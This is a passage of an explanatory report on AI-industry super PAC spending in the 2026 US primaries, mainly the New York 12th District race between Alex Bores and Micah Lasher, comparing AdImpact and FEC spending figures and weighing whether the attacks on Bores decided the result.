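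Other groups also spent money on some of the same winning candidates. Elect Chicago Women, which is aligned with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, spent $9.8 million on Bean and one other Illinois candidate, far more than Think Big spent on Bean. In Georgia, the crypto super PAC Defend American Jobs paid for a $64,000 mailing for Gaines, according to Follow the Crypto. The crypto and AI groups also share some donors. Andreessen Horowitz and its executives have given heavily to both the crypto network Fairshake and Leading the Future, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* (2026).

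Gober's race is stronger evidence that the money mattered. He was running for an open seat, and AdImpact found that American Mission paid for nearly half of all advertising supporting him. The money may also have mattered in Allred's race, because he defeated a sitting congresswoman, Julie Johnson. Neither result shows what would have happened without the ads.

Public First's record looks weaker when measured by dollars instead of candidates. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which uses FEC filings, found that 54% of all outside money in the year's House and Senate primaries backed the eventual nominee. Support for Bores, who lost, accounts for $13.2 million of the $23.3 million that Citation Needed attributes to Public First, so at most 44% of that spending could have backed winners. Leading the Future does much better by this measure. By the end of June, it had spent more than $1 million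 of its roughly $24 million on Jackson, and its largest campaign was against Bores.

A wider count of crypto and AI money in White's *Election results* shows the same gap. The groups got the primary result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, but only 72% of their dollars were on the winning side because they lost some of the expensive races.

Backing a likely winner may still be worth the money. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy is "to elect kindred spirits", people who already agree with the group. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice said that candidates notice who spends on their behalf, and that other lawmakers may fear angering an industry with so much to spend. On that view, a network can gain influence without changing any result, though a list of wins can't measure that influence.

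In Utah, Public First supported Maloy over Phil Lyman, although the two had similar concerns about a disputed data centre. The group said it chose Maloy because she had worked on AI regulation. Lyman suspected the real reason was the group's co-founder, Chris Stewart, who held Maloy's seat before her.

### After the primaries

Both networks spent much less once the nominations were settled. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, who combined FEC records with independent race ratings. Leading the Future reported that it still had $34 million in cash across its network, according to Bot Mutiny.

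Two super PACs linked to the network did spend heavily on one race late in the campaign, putting $4.8 million into supporting Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, but she lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Five percent of the networks' spending up to late October would have been only about $3 million, so either much of the South Carolina money came after Sledge's count, or the race was not yet contested in the ratings he used.

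Campaign-finance and industry observers told Sledge that the super PACs had pulled back because they realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Cost may also be a reason, since the same money buys a far smaller share of the advertising in a toss-up than in a safe-seat primary.

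## What happened in New York's 12th District?

Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District on June 23, 2026, with about 39% of the vote. Alex Bores, the candidate the two AI networks were fighting over, came second with about 35%. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) puts Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, at 11%, Nina Schwalbe at 7%, and George Conway, a lawyer known for attacking Trump, at 6%.

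The district covers the middle of Manhattan, from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. It is a safe Democratic seat, and it was open because Congressman Jerrold Nadler was retiring.

### Why Bores became the main target

Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The law requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) ranks it among the strictest state rules for large AI companies. When Bores entered the race in October 2025, he promised to pursue similar rules in Congress.

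Leading the Future prefers national rules, which explains why it objected to a state law but not why it singled out Bores. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story, notes that Lasher, also a state assemblyman, co-sponsored the same law and faced no comparable attacks from the industry.

The most likely explanation is that Bores was the law's best-known champion. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. In this case the signal was that the industry will spend against anyone who leads a push for AI rules without its input. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the industry's spending, similarly told NPR that the real audience was other candidates, because one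 junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law in the next couple of years.

### From AI rules to immigration

Think Big, Leading the Future's committee for Democratic races, began attacking Bores in December 2025. One early ad warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU.

By January, Think Big's new ads had turned to immigration. They tied Bores to ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, through his old job at Palantir, a data company that has worked on immigration enforcement. City & State (2026) noted that this could be a potent attack in a district where the candidates were expected to compete over how best to fight Trump. Lasher had just travelled to Minneapolis to join protests against ICE after federal agents killed two people there.

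Bores says he left Palantir during Trump's first term because of concerns about this work. He and Think Big therefore agreed that he had worked there but disagreed about how it reflected on him. The attack was also awkward because Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a donor to Leading the Future. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes Lonsdale, Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman as major Trump donors, so a group financed by Trump's supporters was telling Manhattan Democrats that Bores was too close to Trump's immigration policy.

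### The groups that backed Bores

Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the Public First network, entered the race in February with $450,000. By then Think Big had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages, according to Bloomberg Government. In March the attackers were still outspending the other side by more than three to one, $1.95 million to $602,208, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*.

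Two more super PACs joined on Bores's side:

- You Can Push Back, whose only disclosed donor was the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Larsen, who is also an Anthropic investor, told The New York Times that Think Big's attacks disgusted him and that he wanted to be a counterweight.
- Dream NYC, which had received most of its disclosed money, nearly $300,000, from one Anthropic employee. It ran an ad about who was paying for Think Big.

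Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign. Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* lists $186,000 from employees of Anthropic, $73,800 from employees of Google and $57,500 from employees of OpenAI. OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the attacks on Bores.

Bores's own campaign did not buy its first ad in New York until May 11, according to AIChief, which summarises a story in The Verge. Before then, most voters who saw an ad about him saw one from a super PAC.

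Spending was heaviest at the end of the race. AdImpact had counted $7.85 million of advertising from all sides by May 10, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Nearly 30 percent of ad spending to-date is via streaming*. Five weeks later, AdImpact's count was $19.84 million. Jobs and Democracy spent about 70% of its money for the race in the last two weeks. It reported a total of $3.9 million in a June 10 filing, and its final total was $13.2 million by Citation Needed's count of FEC records.

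### AdImpact's figures beside the FEC's

Of the $19.84 million that AdImpact counted through June 14, outside groups spent $15.53 million and the candidates spent $4.31 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Of the candidates' total, Conway's campaign spent $2.5 million and Schlossberg's spent $400,000, which leaves about $1.4 million for Lasher, Bores and the other candidates.

The biggest advertiser was Stand for New York, a non-AI super PAC supporting Lasher, which spent $7 million. The three AI-linked groups that the project names together spent about the same amount, roughly 35% of all advertising in the race.

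| Group | Position | AdImpact, through June 14 | FEC, about June 4 | FEC, whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | Over $2.7 million | $4.17 million | $8.15 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | For Bores | $2.5 million | $3.01 million | $13.2 million |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | Over $1.8 million | $1.90 million | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | Not given | $0.58 million | About $2.8 million, by subtraction |
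| Stand for New York | For Lasher | $7 million | – | – |

The June 4 column comes from Transformer. By that date, all three groups with figures in both columns had reported more to the FEC than AdImpact had found ten days later. The gap is nearly $1.5 million for Think Big and small for You Can Push Back, whose total came from a single filing.

Part of the difference is probably timing, since a purchase reported to the FEC may cover airtime up to the election, while AdImpact's count stopped on June 14. If mail, texts and print ads made up 14% of Think Big's spending in this race, as they did across all its races through April, they would account for around $600,000 of its gap.

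### The final totals

AdImpact's final figure for the primary was about $26.3 million, according to news coverage. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reports that AdImpact ranked it the second most expensive House primary on record. Only the 2026 Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th District, where Congressman Thomas Massie lost his seat, cost more.

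The Wesleyan Media Project's tables, which use AdImpact's data, offer a direct check on the dollar figure. They show $19.84 million through June 14 and another $7 million between June 15 and August 9, nearly all of it by primary day. The sum, $26.84 million, is slightly above the reported total, as expected from a count that runs seven weeks past the vote. It also exceeds the $24.8 million that AdImpact counted in the 2024 primary in New York's 16th District.

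According to FEC-based counts, the AI-linked groups alone spent about $27 million. AdImpact's total of $26.84 million is similar but cannot be measuring the same thing, because it also includes spending by the candidates and Stand for New York. The candidates spent $5.3 million across the two periods, and Stand for New York had spent $7 million by June 14. Subtracting both from AdImpact's total leaves $14.5 million. Even that is too high for the AI-linked groups, since it still includes whatever Stand for New York spent in the last nine days and all the advertising by groups with no clear link to AI.

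AdImpact therefore recorded at most a little over half of what the AI-linked groups reported to the FEC, a shortfall of at least $12.9 million.

Jobs and Democracy accounts for much of the gap between AdImpact's figures and the FEC filings. AdImpact put the group's ad spending at $2.5 million as of June 14 and found $5.96 million of advertising by all outside groups after that date. If Jobs and Democracy had paid for all of those later ads, its AdImpact total would be about $8.5 million, still $4.7 million less than it reported to the FEC.

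Mail and texts can't easily explain a gap this large. At Think Big's earlier rate of 14%, mail, texts and print ads would come to less than $4 million of the $27 million. Production costs and commissions would add something, but digital advertising may explain more of the gap. In its June 10 filing, Jobs and Democracy split about $422,000 almost evenly between a "digital buy" and a "TV buy", without naming any websites or channels. AdImpact would have missed any digital ads placed outside the few platforms it tracks, and it may have underestimated the cost of streaming ads. The filings aren't detailed enough to show how much each of these contributed.

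### Why the FEC-based counts differ

Even counts based on FEC filings range from $21.3 million to more than $29 million for the race. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of another Verge article, gives the most exact breakdown: $19.26 million for Bores and $8.15 million against, or $27.41 million in all.

| Total | Source | Date | Groups included |
|---|---|---|---|
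| $21.3 million | Sledge | October 29 | Think Big and Jobs and Democracy |
| Over $23 million | WYSU | Updated July 14 | Groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic, probably the same two plus Dream NYC |
| About $26 million | City & State, partly from Politico | Just after the vote | Think Big, Anthropic-linked groups and You Can Push Back |
| $27.4 million | AInauten | After the vote | Probably all four groups |
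| Over $29 million | WYSU | Updated July 14 | "AI and tech groups", not listed |

The totals differ mostly because they count different groups. Think Big's $8.15 million and Jobs and Democracy's $13.2 million add up to Sledge's figure. Larsen's $3.3 million brings the sum to about $24.7 million. The remaining $2.8 million, roughly, most likely came from Dream NYC, which would have had to spend heavily in June to reach that amount. Without Larsen's money, the other three groups total about $24 million, which fits NPR's "more than $23 million".

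The totals also depend on the cut-off date. On June 17, six days before the vote, Brown and colleagues reported $7.6 million in spending against Bores and more than $10 million for him from groups partly funded by Anthropic. His opponents had nearly finished spending by then, but his supporters had not.

It is unclear whether Nuestro PAC's spending was linked to AI. The group, which says it supports Latino interests, spent more than $3 million attacking Lasher in a race with no leading Latino candidate. Its June 9 FEC filing lists $1 million for television and $750,000 for digital ads, and a filing two days later adds $64,500 for mail. One of its main donors, Somos PAC, had recently received a large donation from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's fund. City & State suggests that the spending may have been part of the AI fight. An indirect donation is weak evidence, so Nuestro's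 spending does not belong in the AI-linked total without more evidence.

### Did the attacks defeat Bores?

The two networks were already arguing about this in March, when each gave Transformer a poll that suited its case. Public First's poll showed Bores in the lead, while Leading the Future's showed him third.

| Candidate | Public First poll | Leading the Future poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
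| Lasher | 19% | 6% | 39% |
| Bores | 20% | 11% | 35% |
| Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 11% |
| Conway | 13% | 13% | 6% |

A third poll, for Conway's campaign, also put Schlossberg first and Bores at 11%, as Leading the Future's had. Public First's poll was closer to the final order, but it may not have been more accurate in March, since many voters were still undecided. Measured from either group's poll, Bores's share rose substantially over the next three months, while Think Big spent another $6 million against him.

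That rise is the main evidence for the view that the attacks helped Bores. WYSU reports that the ads, mailers and texts seem mostly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. By May he was the subject of a New York Magazine cover story. Bores took the same view on election night, when he said his opponents "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" and had failed. But his supporters spent more than twice as much as Think Big did, so their ads may account for much of his rise. Without the attacks, though, Larsen would have had no reason to spend his $3.3 million, and the Public First network might have spent far less.

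The argument that the attacks beat Bores is based on the close result. If about 2% of voters had switched from Lasher to Bores, the race would have been a tie, and $8 million of negative advertising could plausibly have persuaded that many.

Several other factors could also explain the result. Lasher had worked for Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nadler chose him as his successor, Hochul endorsed him, and Bloomberg put $10 million into Stand for New York. Prediction markets gave Lasher a large lead in March, when the AI-linked groups had spent less than a tenth of their eventual total. That early lead is evidence against the idea that Think Big changed who won.

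Some of the support for Bores may also have lost him votes. His opponents argued that he would be beholden to Anthropic, and some said he would be friendly to the crypto industry because of Larsen's money.

Bores had more outside money behind him over the whole race, but much of it came when there was little time left to use it. Groups spent about $19.3 million for him and Nuestro PAC spent more than $3 million against Lasher, while Think Big spent $8.15 million and Bloomberg $10 million on the other side. In the weeks when many voters were making up their minds, Bores's side trailed in advertising. According to AdImpact, Stand for New York and Think Big had put $9.7 million into advertising by June 14, compared with $4.3 million from Jobs and Democracy and You Can Push Back, which backed Bores.

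### What each network got

Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the nomination went to Lasher, another supporter of the RAISE Act. According to Rogelberg, Lasher has promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" interested in the race. For that reason, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) rejects the ideas that the money simply worked and that future candidates will now avoid the subject of AI.

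Public First lost the race it had spent the most on. Its co-founder Brad Carson told The Information that the result was a "tactical defeat" and that he hoped it would build support for the group's agenda. Kovacevich thought the network had wanted to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. He did not expect the two sides to fight over a single candidate on this scale again soon.
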